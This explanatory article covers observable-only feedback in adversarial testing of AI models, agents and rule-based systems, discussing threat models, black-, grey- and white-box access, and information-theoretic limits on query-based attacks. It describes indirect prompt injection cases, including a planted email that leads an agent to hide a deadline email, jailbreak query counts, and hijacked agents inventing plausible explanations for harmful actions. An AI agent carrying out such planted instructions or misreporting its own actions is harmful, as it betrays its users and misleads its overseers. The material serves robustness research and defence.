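# Observable-only feedback: testing a system with adversaries that cannot see inside it

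## What does it mean to limit a testing adversary to what it can observe?

A robustness test measures how well a system holds up when a person or program, called the testing adversary, tries to make it fail. The system can be an AI model, an agent that uses software tools, or a rule-based program. One common limit on the adversary is observable-only feedback, which means it learns how its attempts went only from signals the system shows to the outside.

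An online shop might use a program to approve or decline refund claims. The program contains a list of rules, gives each claim a fraud score, and declines claims that score above a cut-off. To find out whether a dishonest claim can get through, a tester has an attacker submit claims to a copy of the program. For each claim, the attacker gets back one word, "approved" or "declined", and can then change the claim and try again. It never sees the rules, the score, or how close the score came to the cut-off. Some real services reveal just as little. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), give the example of a face-recognition tool that returns only match or mismatch.

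The tester could feed the gate random claims instead, but random trials are bad at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. An attacker searches for the failure and uses each answer to decide where to look next.

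The test harness is the software that carries claims in and answers out. Its settings determine the observation interface, which is the exact list of signals the attacker receives, with their precision and timing. For the refund gate, the list contains only one signal.

### One restriction among five

A threat model is the full set of assumptions a tester makes about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues group these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They want them written down because a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Dividing the assumptions further, into five parts, makes the effect of observable-only feedback easier to see.

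The goal is whatever counts as a failure, here a refund for a claim that the shop's policy excludes. Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows about the gate before its first claim. Feedback is what the attacker gets back during the test. The permitted actions are what the attacker may submit or alter, and the budget is how many attempts (the query budget), how much time and how much computing power it may use.

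Observable-only feedback restricts only the feedback an attacker gets. The attacker may still have read the gate's design documents last month, or own ten thousand old claims with the shop's decisions attached. Suya and colleagues, who sorted 164 published attacks on image classifiers, classified the detail of the feedback separately from the data an attacker already holds. They found attacks in which the attacker sees only the predicted label but has plenty of data from the same distribution as the target's training set. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for outside evaluators of AI models. It treats access to the model, information about the model and time as three separate things that a company can grant or withhold. The time can be very short. Two outside evaluators,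 Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Many researchers think a test should not limit the adversary's computing power at all. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took the same position in *The Attacker Moves Second*, when they set out to break 12 defences for language models. They make an exception for defences that, like good encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not for those that would take a few days on rented processors. So an attacker that gets one word per claim may still compute for any length of time between claims.

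### The notation

Write s for the internal state of the system: the gate's rules, the scores, the logs, all of it. The observation interface is a function O that turns this state into what the attacker sees, so that o = O(s). For the gate, O throws away everything except one word. After t attempts the attacker has seen o₁, …, oₜ and holds some memory mₜ, and it picks its next action by a rule π:

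aₜ₊₁ = π(o₁, …, oₜ; mₜ)

The restriction is that the state s appears in the brackets only through O. The attacker's prior knowledge is in m₀, the memory it starts with. π chooses from the permitted actions, and the budget limits t and the computation used for π. When a tester narrows O, the prior knowledge, permitted actions and budget stay the same.

Suppose two gates have different internal rules, but both return the same word for any given sequence of claims. An attacker that starts with the same memory will behave the same way towards both, or with the same probabilities if it picks at random, so it cannot tell them apart however much computing it does.

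*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) uses a fuller version of this set-up, treating attack and defence as a game in which each player acts on partial observations of the full state. The attacker, working against an image classifier, sees only the classifier's chosen label. It does not know the model's weights, or even whether an active defence is altering the answers, and it is limited to 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 queries, depending on the run.

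### Unable to read the inside, or unable to read at all

Semantic access means being able to read and interpret the system's internal contents, such as its rules, weights or reasoning. A tester who rules it out may mean only that the adversary cannot look inside, or may mean the much stricter condition that it also cannot interpret the signals it receives. An attacker under the stricter rule is a non-semantic adversary. It can tell "approved" from "declined" but doesn't know what either means, as if the outputs were 0 and 1.

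*Observable-Outcome Reactivity Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability* (McFadzean, 2026), which names ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, tests a simulated governance system with a central program called the kernel. It lists the two conditions on its adversaries separately. The adversaries are "kernel-external", meaning they have no access to the kernel's logic, and "non-semantic", meaning the outcomes they observe carry no interpreted meaning for them.

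The refund gate shows how far apart these are. Let the gate reply in sentences, for instance "We can't refund this item without a photo of the damage", and let the attacker be a language model. The model still cannot see the rules or the fraud score, so it satisfies the condition about looking inside. But it knows what a photo is and what damage is, and it can guess from one refusal what a better claim would contain. A non-semantic adversary would receive the same sentence as, say, signal 17. It could find out only by repeated trial that signal 17 tends to follow some claims and not others. (Whether a sentence like that gives away part of a rule, and so should count as an outside signal at all, is a borderline case.)

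One way to check which kind of adversary a test used is to replace each distinct message with its own arbitrary code number. The non-semantic adversary will do exactly as well as before, provided someone tells it which outcomes to seek, but the language model will lose most of its advantage.

Attackers of language models normally read the replies. In the threat model of *SoK* (2026), a survey of attempts to talk models out of their safety rules, black-box attackers observe the model's responses, "including refusals", and revise their prompts accordingly. A test that uses only non-semantic adversaries does not cover this kind of attacker, even if both kinds work from outside the model.

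### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual terms for access are older and less precise. With black-box access, an adversary can only query a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, it can also inspect weights, code and internal states. Grey-box access falls between the two, but people disagree about how to define it.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a grey-box attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Charnock and colleagues use grey-box to mean limited access to internals, such as hidden activations or log-probabilities, which are the model's scores for each possible next word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, study investigations after something has gone wrong, and their grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but none of the model's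 internals. They call the white-, grey- and black-box labels "a coarse procedural shorthand", which seems fair.

Even the term "black-box" has no settled meaning. Nasr and colleagues count an attacker who receives the model's output scores as black-box, while another paper would class an evaluator with the same log-probabilities as grey-box. The black-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe sometimes includes the model's written chain of thought, which looks much like internal content.

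NIST's definition of a black-box attack also differs from observable-only feedback. NIST requires the attacker to have little or no knowledge of the system, while observable-only feedback limits only what the attacker learns during the test. An attacker who has memorised the refund gate's whole rulebook and then sees only "approved" or "declined" would fall under observable-only feedback but would not meet NIST's definition.

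In 2018, Athalye and colleagues complained that earlier work used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different threat models, often giving the same word several meanings. Instead of redefining the terms, they listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time, and, if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may send queries and what kind of output it gets. The entry on randomness shows why a list is better than a label. Several defences of the time made random changes to an image before classifying it. The attacker in the "white-box" tests knew the distribution of those changes but not the values drawn, and a reader could not have learned this from the label alone.

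*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), another survey, formalizes this sort of list. It represents each kind of information as an oracle, which takes a query and returns an answer. Roughly, one oracle dominates another if an efficient procedure can work out the second's answers from the first's. An oracle that returns all of a classifier's scores dominates one that returns only the top label, since anyone can pick out the highest score. The reverse does not hold, because many different sets of scores have the same top label. Some oracles cannot be ranked against each other, and the access of an attacker who has both is described by the pair. Access therefore does not always fit the single scale from less to more that the terms black, grey and white suggest.

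### What the adversary does with the signals

Two attackers with the same observation interface can use it very differently. McFadzean's January 2026 series of simulations increases the adversary's abilities one grade at a time, and the grades are easy to apply to the refund gate.

A fixed adversary ignores the system's responses. In *Intentional Fixed Misuse Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Recovery* (McFadzean, 2026), its actions depend only on the time and on settings chosen beforehand. It would send the same padded claim to the gate every Monday, whatever came back. A reactive adversary remembers only the last outcome and takes it into account. It might ask for a small refund after "declined" and a large one after "approved".

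A stateful adversary adds memory and fixed rules for using it. For example, it could switch to a different kind of claim after three refusals in a row. A learning adversary changes its behaviour based on what has earned reward. One learner in *Bounded State and Bounded Learning Are Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability* (McFadzean, 2026) chooses among 16 timing patterns and keeps a running score of the reward each one earns. In the simulations, however, the scores converged, which gave it little reason to prefer any pattern. Another learner keeps adjusting the weights on five ready-made strategies. In the notation, a learner's running scores are part of mₜ, so the distinction between stateful and learning adversaries partly depends on how they are described.

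"Adaptive" has more than one meaning. McFadzean reserves it for adversaries that learn, optimise or maintain a strategy. Researchers on machine-learning security usually mean something else. Athalye and colleagues, for example, call an attack adaptive if someone builds it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call such attacks "adapted", and use "self-adaptive" for attacks that adjust themselves during the test in response to what the system does. In the broad sense, "adaptive" covers both kinds.

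Observable-only feedback limits only what an attacker can use to adjust its attacks. The attacker may still know about the defence, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying one that doesn't. In their view, withstanding such an attacker is a bare minimum and gives no evidence that the defence will withstand later attacks.

### Why testers impose the restriction

The most obvious reason to limit an adversary this way is to match the attacker a system will actually face. A dishonest customer of the shop sees only the gate's answer. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through interfaces that are open for normal use. How often real attackers see so little is debatable and depends on the system. Carlini and colleagues would expect very different tests for a spam detector facing outsiders who cannot directly access the model and a self-driving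 car's vision system whose worst-case robustness someone wants to know.

Another reason to limit the adversary is to isolate the effect of one capability. *Exercised Internal State Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability* (McFadzean, 2026) gives the adversary a memory but still withholds learning, interpretation of the signals and access to the kernel. If this adversary does more damage than its memoryless predecessor, memory is the likely cause. The comparison is useful even if no real attacker resembles the adversary.

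Cost and secrecy are also reasons to limit a tester's access, and they probably explain much of the restriction on commercial AI models. Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Deeper access requires safeguards, which take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people with the experience to set them up. Deeper access can also leak confidential information. An evaluator who analyses log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who reviews models for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

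These last two motives concern the tester's circumstances, so they are no reason to think a real attacker would see as little. Better tools may also weaken them. Charnock and colleagues expect that companies can reduce the risk of leaks through structured access, meaning interfaces that let evaluators run some grey-box and white-box analyses without holding the model's parameters.

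## Which signals count as observable?

The refund gate returned one word per claim. Many deployed systems reveal more than that, and what they reveal differs from person to person. An attacker who uses a system directly as a customer sees its replies. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in an email or web page for someone else's AI agent to read, and may never see a reply.

### The signals, from poorest to richest

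The least informative signal is whether an attempt succeeded. A dishonest customer who receives a payout learns only that the claim passed every check, not what the checks were.

The label a system chooses for a request reveals a little more if there are several possible outcomes, such as "approved", "declined" and "sent to a human". The system normally returns this label to whoever made the request, and it shows which side of the system's internal boundaries the request fell on.

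Probabilities also show how close the request came to a boundary. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each one to the caller. The caller is normally the business using the model, not the person whose complaint it is sorting. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attacked seven decision models, three of which report probabilities to two decimal places and four to four places. Suppose an attacker's edit raises the probability of the answer it wants from 0.001 to 0.004. A model that rounds to two places shows 0.00 both times, while one that rounds to four shows the gain.

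Whoever is talking to the system can see the full text of its reply. The reply may reveal which part of a request caused a problem, or repeat some of the system's hidden instructions, but it does not reliably show what happened inside the system. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for a harmful action.

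A short error message or reason code can reveal more about a system's internals than a long reply, because it often corresponds to a single check. A customer who receives a "missing photo" code learns that the gate has a rule about photos. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that a filter blocks before the model responds from requests that the model itself refuses. An attacker who could tell these apart would know which layer had stopped the request.

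Anyone who gets a reply can time it. If the gate puts suspicious claims through a slow extra check, a late "declined" shows that the claim reached that check. Similarly, a bill that charges for hidden reasoning can show how long that reasoning was.

Tool actions are the searches, messages and file changes an agent makes. They show what the agent decided to do, even if it reports something else in its reply. According to Dziemian and colleagues, most agent products give users a log of these actions, although it is usually too long for a person to check properly. An outsider sees only the actions that involve something the outsider controls. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safer command line for agents, assumes this kind of adversary. The adversary cannot see what passes between the agent and its language model, but it can see the address of any page the agent requests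 from the adversary's server.

Displayed reasoning is the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Of the signals on this list, it is the closest to a stated reason for a decision. Dziemian and colleagues note that frontier providers typically do not show users the raw version.

Status indicators, such as "under review" or "account restricted", describe the system's condition rather than its response to one request. They can reveal information that no single reply does, such as that the gate now treats a customer as risky. Who sees them depends on the product.

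This order is rough because some signals, like some of Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles, cannot be ranked against each other. For example, neither a label nor a delay can be worked out from the other.

### Would the attacker receive it in deployment?

One workable criterion is to count a signal as observable if the modelled attacker would receive it in deployment, with the same precision and timing. This criterion can add signals to a test as well as remove them. For example, a harness that relays every "declined" after the same fixed interval hides how long the system took to respond, which a real customer could measure, and so makes the attacker too weak.

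It also means that no signal is observable in itself. The same signal can reach one attacker and not another:

| Signal | Customer using the system directly | Author of a planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Usually, when the result arrives | Only if some effect reaches the author |
| Chosen label | Yes, if the system replies with one | No |
| Probabilities | Only if the service returns them | No |
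| Reply text, error messages, reason codes | Yes | Only if the agent writes back |
| Delay | Yes | Roughly, from when an effect arrives |
| Cost | Yes, on the customer's own bill | No |
| Tool actions | If the product shows a log | Only those that touch something the author controls |
| Displayed reasoning | If the product displays it | No |
| Status indicators | If the product shows them to customers | No |

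Displayed reasoning is a hard case because reading a system's reasoning is part of semantic access. It still counts as observable if the product shows it to the attacker. If customers see the whole text, a test that hides it understates what they can learn. If they see a summary, the harness should pass on the summary. If the product hides its raw reasoning, an adversary who reads it in a test has more information than a customer would. The refund gate's sentence about a photo of the damage, a borderline case earlier, is also observable because the customer reads it, even though it reveals part of a rule.

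Whether a coarse status category counts as observable depends on whether anyone sends it to the attacker, and how often. Computing the category from internal state doesn't rule it out, since the system computes "approved" and "declined" that way too. A status page that changes once a day gives the attacker much less information than a category that the harness reports after every attempt. The criterion is harder to apply to a purely simulated system, such as the one whose status categories McFadzean's adversaries can see, because there is no deployment to compare it with. The designer of such a system can only state who is supposed to receive the category and why.

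Confirmation that an attack worked may be the hardest case, because testers tend to take it for granted. In one scenario from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an agent reads a fake marketing email while checking a user's inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a different email, about an important deadline, as read and leaves it out of its summary. The sender of a real marketing email would see neither result. Participants in the competition saw the agent's response to every attempt and could then ask for an automatic verdict. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. They also saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would normally see less.

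In other attacks, the attacker can see the result. If the goal is to make the same agent send private data to the attacker's server, the attacker knows the attack worked when the data arrives. So the tester has to apply the criterion separately to each goal, even when the agent and the attacker stay the same. An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the agent can also see whether an attack works, but only on the copy.

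### Two observation interfaces from 2026

Birur and colleagues describe their adversary as the subject of a decision, or anyone else who can write into the evidence, such as the person who filed a complaint. This adversary can add text to one field of the record. Each query returns the chosen answer and the probability of every option "and nothing further", so the adversary cannot see weights, gradients or training data.

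The paper claims to grant the adversary only what such a party has in practice. That seems too generous to the person who filed the complaint, who would not normally receive the company's probabilities. To get them, the person would need an account with the same model provider and would have to reproduce the company's question and its list of answers. The adversary in the threat model also pays for each call, which fits an account holder better than a complainant. By the deployment criterion, the probabilities are observable only to the account holder.

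*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who plants text in one outside source that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker has no access to the system prompt, the user's instruction or the model's parameters. It can watch the agent's "externally visible output trajectory", the sequence of the agent's actions and the results its tools return, but not its hidden states, attention weights or logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities).

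Here too, the interface fits some attackers better than others. The owner of a web page would not usually see everything an agent did after reading it. Kim and colleagues' adversary likewise sees only the effects that reach it, but it knows the agent's system message, which Chen and colleagues' attacker does not. It has more prior knowledge and less feedback than Chen and colleagues' attacker, so neither threat model is stricter overall.

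Neither *JevBreak* nor *IterInject* lets its attacker see inside the system, but they test different things because one attacker sees only numbers and the other sees only actions.

### How a test harness gives away too much

Automated tests often use a second language model as a judge, and the attacker may see the judge's verdict. In *SecPO* (2026), a method for training models to resist planted instructions, the judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10 and gives the attacker advice for the next one. Human attackers also received graded scores in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which describes Gandalf, a game about attacking AI systems. The game's designers avoided language-model judges for those scores because players could have attacked the judge instead of the system.

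A judge's score breaks the restriction if the judge sees something the attacker can't. If the judge reads only a reply that the attacker also reads, the score adds no new information about the system, because the attacker could have run its own judge. But the judge in *SecPO* reads the target model's response, which the author of a planted email would often never see, so its score from 1 to 10 leaks information to that attacker. The extra feedback makes sense in *SecPO*, which needs a strong attacker to train against. However, the resulting success rate shouldn't be taken as that of an attacker without such feedback.

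Liu and colleagues' system, which trains an attacker by rewarding successful attempts, uses scorers with more inside information. In one task, the attacker must get personal data past a detector, and the reward is based on the detector's confidence about each piece of text. In another, the attacker tries to extract hidden instructions, and the scorer compares the reply with a reference collection of prompts. For some targets, an attack also earns an intermediate score if it gets past the input filter but the model then refuses. The attacker may never read these scores, but training adjusts its weights to raise them. In the notation used earlier, information from the scores ends up in the memory mₜ, so the scores belong in the observation interface.

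A judge can also send false signals. Liu and colleagues collected 274 cases in which their judge, Opus 4.8, had marked an attack as successful although the judge's written reasons suggested a different kind of bad behaviour. One author reviewed all of them and found that no attack had achieved its goal. The team selected these cases because they looked suspicious, so the judge's error rate can't be estimated from them. But they show that an attacker in a test may be learning from confirmations that no real system would give.

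A harness can give the adversary an extra power as well as extra signals. In *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation*, Sony and Ding (2026) found that their own simulator did this. It simulates consensus protocols, which let a group of computers agree on a shared record even if some of them fail. One computer leads the group and regularly sends the others a heartbeat message. If a follower receives nothing for long enough, it starts an election for a new leader. The simulated adversary was supposed only to delay messages, up to a limit K.

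In the first version of the simulator, each step of the message scheduler also advanced the protocol's clock by one tick. Delaying a message takes steps, so the adversary also ran down the followers' timers. In the second version, the clock advanced one tick every N steps, where N is the number of computers. Sony and Ding kept the protocol, adversary, network and random seeds the same.

They simulated five computers running the Multi-Paxos protocol, with 20 seeds at each of seven values of K, and counted the runs in which the group held an additional election after the one it needed to replace a failed leader. With the first clock, this happened in no runs at K = 0, 5% at K = 6, 50% at K = 10, 75% at K = 11 and 100% at K = 14. With the second clock, it happened in none of the 140 runs. The results were similar for Raft, another protocol. With the first clock, every nonzero delay limit they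 tried, from 5 to 30, produced at least one additional election. The second clock produced none, even when they ran it for the same 400 ticks.

One matched pair of Multi-Paxos runs shows the mechanism. The group settled in 176 steps with the first clock and 191 with the second, but those steps took 175 ticks on the first clock and only 38 on the second.

Part of the contrast comes from how many steps each clock counts as a tick. With five computers, a tick on the second clock takes five steps, so the same delay uses up a fifth as much of a follower's timeout. The adversary could still force an additional election by holding back heartbeats for longer. When the follower's timeout was 20 ticks, a delay limit of 150 steps, or 30 ticks, was enough. The second clock therefore reduced the adversary's control of time without removing it, and Sony and Ding do not present it as an exact model of real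 time. Even so, their first results had measured the effect of two adversary powers, although the threat model included only one.

The same error could spoil a test of the refund gate. Suppose the gate locks an account for a day after three refusals. If the harness moves its clock forward by a day with every claim, the attacker will never encounter the lock.

### When two internal states look the same

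In the earlier notation, an observer who looks once at a system in state s sees o = O(s). Two states s and s′ are equivalent for that observer if O(s) = O(s′) or, when the system behaves randomly, if both states produce each observation with the same probability. A testing adversary also acts and looks again, so two states are equivalent for a whole test only if they produce the same observations, or the same probabilities of observations, after every sequence of actions the adversary could take.

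Computer security has had a related idea since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference. They model a system as a machine with users, states and commands, plus an output function that gives what each user sees in each state. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, G′, if nothing that G does affects what G′ sees. To check this, take any history of commands w and delete every command that came from G, which leaves a shorter history p_G(w). For every user u in G′, the output must be the same after both histories:

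wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ

Let G be the shop's fraud analysts, who can change the gate's cut-off, and let G′ be its customers. Noninterference would mean that changing the cut-off never altered an answer a customer received. A working gate cannot satisfy this, because the cut-off is meant to alter answers. Observable-only feedback is a much weaker condition. It stops the attacker from reading the cut-off but allows it to learn about the cut-off from the gate's decisions. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave aside this kind of inference, in which someone works out forbidden information from permitted information. They also leave out anything users learn from outside the system. Because their test deletes only actions, it does not protect secrets that were in the machine from the start, such as the gate's original rulebook.

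Recent work on AI agents loosens the definition or uses it only for comparison. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adds an allowed leakage function, which specifies what may pass from the protected side to the visible side. *PACE* (2026), which limits what agents can do with their tools, uses a probabilistic version of noninterference as a reference point but does not claim to achieve it.

Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026), in *Observer-Quotient Security*, start from states instead of actions. They take a set Π of observation channels, such as the reply and its timing, and define the distance between two states x and x′ as the largest difference that any channel in the set reveals:

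d_Π(x, x′) = sup_{π∈Π} TV(π(·|x), π(·|x′))

TV stands for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible observations. States at distance zero are equivalent, and the "observer quotient" is the set of groups of equivalent states. The definition is sound and, as Alpay and Sarıoğlu acknowledge, close to much older ideas about indistinguishability in cryptography.

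For example, two versions of the refund gate might decline the same claims, but version A always answers at once, while version B delays a random half of its refusals by a minute. An observer who sees only the word "declined" cannot distinguish them, so the distance is 0. If the observer can also time the answer, the distance is ½(|1 − ½| + |0 − ½|) = ½. An attacker who initially thought both versions equally likely could then guess the right one 75% of the time after a single refusal.

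Adding a channel can therefore split a group of equivalent states, and Alpay and Sarıoğlu warn that even one extra side channel may invalidate a security proof. Treating small distances as zero is also a problem, because a hundred slight changes to the gate might each go unnoticed but add up to one that any customer would notice.

States that look the same now may also produce different outputs later. Suppose the gate counts refusals and locks an account at the tenth. The customer sees "declined" after both the third refusal and the ninth, so an observer who looks only once can't tell the two states apart. One more refused claim locks the account in the second case but not in the first. Alpay and Sarıoğlu call an unseen change of this kind a hidden continuation, and they define security over a series of observations, with the number of steps stated in advance.

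## How much can an adversary learn from outside signals alone?

An adversary can narrow down what a system contains without seeing inside it, because most replies rule out some possibilities. How fast it can do this depends on how much each reply reveals and how the system is built.

### Two gates that give the same answers

Suppose the refund gate approves any claim up to a hidden cut-off, which is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The attacker sees only "approved" or "declined". It starts by claiming $513. If the gate approves, the cut-off is at least $513, and if it declines, at most $512. Either way, 512 values remain. The next claim cuts those to 256, and after 10 claims only one value is left, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

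Now suppose the shop replaces the cut-off with a code. The gate approves a claim only if it carries the one accepted code out of 1,024, and the attacker again sees only "approved" or "declined". Each refusal now rules out only the code the attacker just tried. At worst, the attacker needs 1,023 refusals to be sure of the code. On average, it needs about 512 attempts.

Information theory measures this difference in bits. An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an answer as likely as heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit. Every answer from the cut-off gate is like that, and 10 of them supply the 10 bits needed to single out one value in 1,024. At the code gate, an approval on the first attempt would carry 10 bits, but it has only one chance in 1,024 of happening. A refusal carries about 0.0014 bits. The average for the first reply is

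(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

Later refusals carry more information because fewer codes are left. Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, works through a smaller version of this problem from a textbook by David MacKay, in which a player searches for a submarine on a grid of 64 squares. The first miss carries 0.0227 bits, the second 0.0230, and a miss with two squares left carries a full bit. A player who misses 63 times gains 6 bits in total, the same as a player who asks six questions that each halve the remaining squares. In the same way, 1,023 refusals from the code gate add up to 10 bits.

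A more detailed signal would help an attacker far more at the code gate than at the cut-off gate. If each code consists of five symbols from an alphabet of four, there are again 1,024 possible codes. If the gate checks a code from left to right, stops at the first wrong symbol, and reveals through its delay how many symbols it accepted, the attacker needs at most three wrong tries for each symbol, or 15 attempts in all instead of 1,023. At the cut-off gate, no signal could save more than nine of the 10 queries. The difficulty therefore depends as much on the structure of the system as on the richness of the signal, and a tester who reports only that the adversary "saw one word per attempt" leaves out the structure.

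### The information bound

The 10 bits in the example are the secret's entropy, usually written H, which measures how uncertain the attacker is at the start. Let I be the most that any single reply can reveal about the secret, on average, given everything the attacker has seen so far. Information from successive replies adds up, so after n queries the attacker has at most n × I bits. To identify the secret for certain it needs all H of them, which gives

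n ≥ H / I

The bound applies to every attacker, regardless of skill or computing power. One way to find an upper limit on I is to count the system's possible replies, since a reply with k possible values carries at most log₂k bits. A reply of "approved" or "declined" carries at most 1 bit. A probability reported to two decimal places has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits, and one reported to four places carries at most 13.3. The decision models that Birur and colleagues attacked reported probabilities at both precisions.

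For the code gate, I is 1 bit, because the reply is a coin flip when two codes are left. The 0.011 bits from the first reply is too low a value to use, since later replies carry more information. Dividing 10 by 0.011 gives a minimum of about 900 queries, but the attacker needs only about 512 on average. Using 1 bit gives a minimum of 10 queries for both gates. The attacker needs exactly 10 at the cut-off gate, but about a hundred times as many in the worst case at the code gate. A query budget below H/I therefore guarantees that no attacker can identify the secret, but a larger budget gives no guarantee either way.

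### Bits leaked by language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this reasoning to attacks on language models. They treat everything the attacker sees after one query as a signal Z, and the property it wants to learn as a target T. I is then the mutual information between Z and T, the average number of bits one reply carries about the target. Their main theorem gives the number of queries needed to bring the attacker's probability of error down to ε:

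N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

The logarithm makes sense if replies are noisy and the attacker repeatedly asks about one fixed fact. Each reply shifts the odds a little, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per query. Going from a 1% error to 0.01% therefore only doubles the number of queries. For a yes-or-no fact with both answers equally likely, Kaneko and Baldwin give a strategy that does about this well. The attacker adds up the evidence for each answer and stops when one is far enough ahead.

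As a law for all attackers, however, the formula claims too much. Take a secret that is a single yes or no, and a reply that reveals it without noise. One query carries 1 bit and leaves no error at all, yet for an error of 0.001 the formula demands about ten queries. The paper also has a version for a secret with K equally likely values, and this one is sound:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I

It is the bound H/I with an allowance for error. For the cut-off gate with an error of 1%, it gives a lower bound of 9 queries, and the true minimum is 10.

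The experiments covered seven models, all now several generations old: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Attackers tried to extract a hidden system prompt, to get a harmful answer, or to recover articles that the researchers had made a model unlearn. The attackers saw the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three. Each attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

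Adaptive attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. Logits helped partly because one of the attacks is guided by how likely the model is to comply instead of refusing. An attacker with logits can read that likelihood directly, while one without them has to estimate it by sampling the model's output.

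Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage on logarithmic scales. If queries are inversely proportional to leakage, the points should fall on a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03. The slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26 for attackers who merely paraphrased their request until something worked. These attackers had the same signals but did not use them, so extra leakage helped them little. Making the models' output less random reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries, and the slope stayed close to −1.

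The paper estimates that seeing reasoning or logits leaks roughly half a bit more per query. Under the inverse law, that can cut the number of queries tenfold only if the answer alone carried about 0.06 bits. The code gate is similar, because its basic signal carries so little information that almost any addition makes the attack much more efficient.

The fit is impressive, but it follows less directly from the theorem than the paper suggests. In the theorem, T is a fixed secret that the replies gradually reveal, whereas in the jailbreak experiments T is whether an attempt succeeded, which can change with every attempt. This difference matters in the code gate, where the attacker knows for certain after each reply whether that code worked but may still be a thousand attempts from finding one that does. The inverse law is better read as a regularity in these experiments than as a proven limit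 on jailbreaks.

The leakage figures are also estimates, made by training a small neural network to predict success from the signals. This kind of method tends to underestimate the information present, so the attacks may be further from the theoretical minimum than they appear in the plots. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), a summary from the institute where both researchers work, says the estimates are approximate and miss side channels such as delays.

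### Matching an attacker who has full access

A trained classifier has no secret with an obvious size in bits, as a cut-off or a code does, and an attacker may not need to know the whole classifier. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) therefore compares an outside attacker with a white-box one. It treats the two kinds of access as ends of a scale set by the number of queries, since an attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know how the classifier labels every input.

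In this setting, a classifier sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker may move each input by a small distance, and succeeds if the classifier then gives the wrong label. An attacker who knew the classifier exactly could cause errors on some fraction η of inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of yes-or-no queries that lets an outside attacker cause errors on half that fraction, for at least 99% of the training sets the classifier might have been trained on. After its last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every input and gets no further feedback.

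This attacker is assumed to have unlimited computing power and to know the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. It doesn't know which examples the classifier was trained on, or any random choices made in training. If it knew both, it could rebuild the classifier without any queries.

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose any single rule for altering inputs works against at most a fraction p of the classifiers that training could have produced. An attacker with q yes-or-no replies can end up with at most 2^q different rules, so together they cover at most a fraction 2^q × p. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, it needs

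q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p)

If p is one in a million and κ is 1%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound is high when training could have produced many classifiers with different weak points. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as high entropy in the decision boundary, the line between the two classes.

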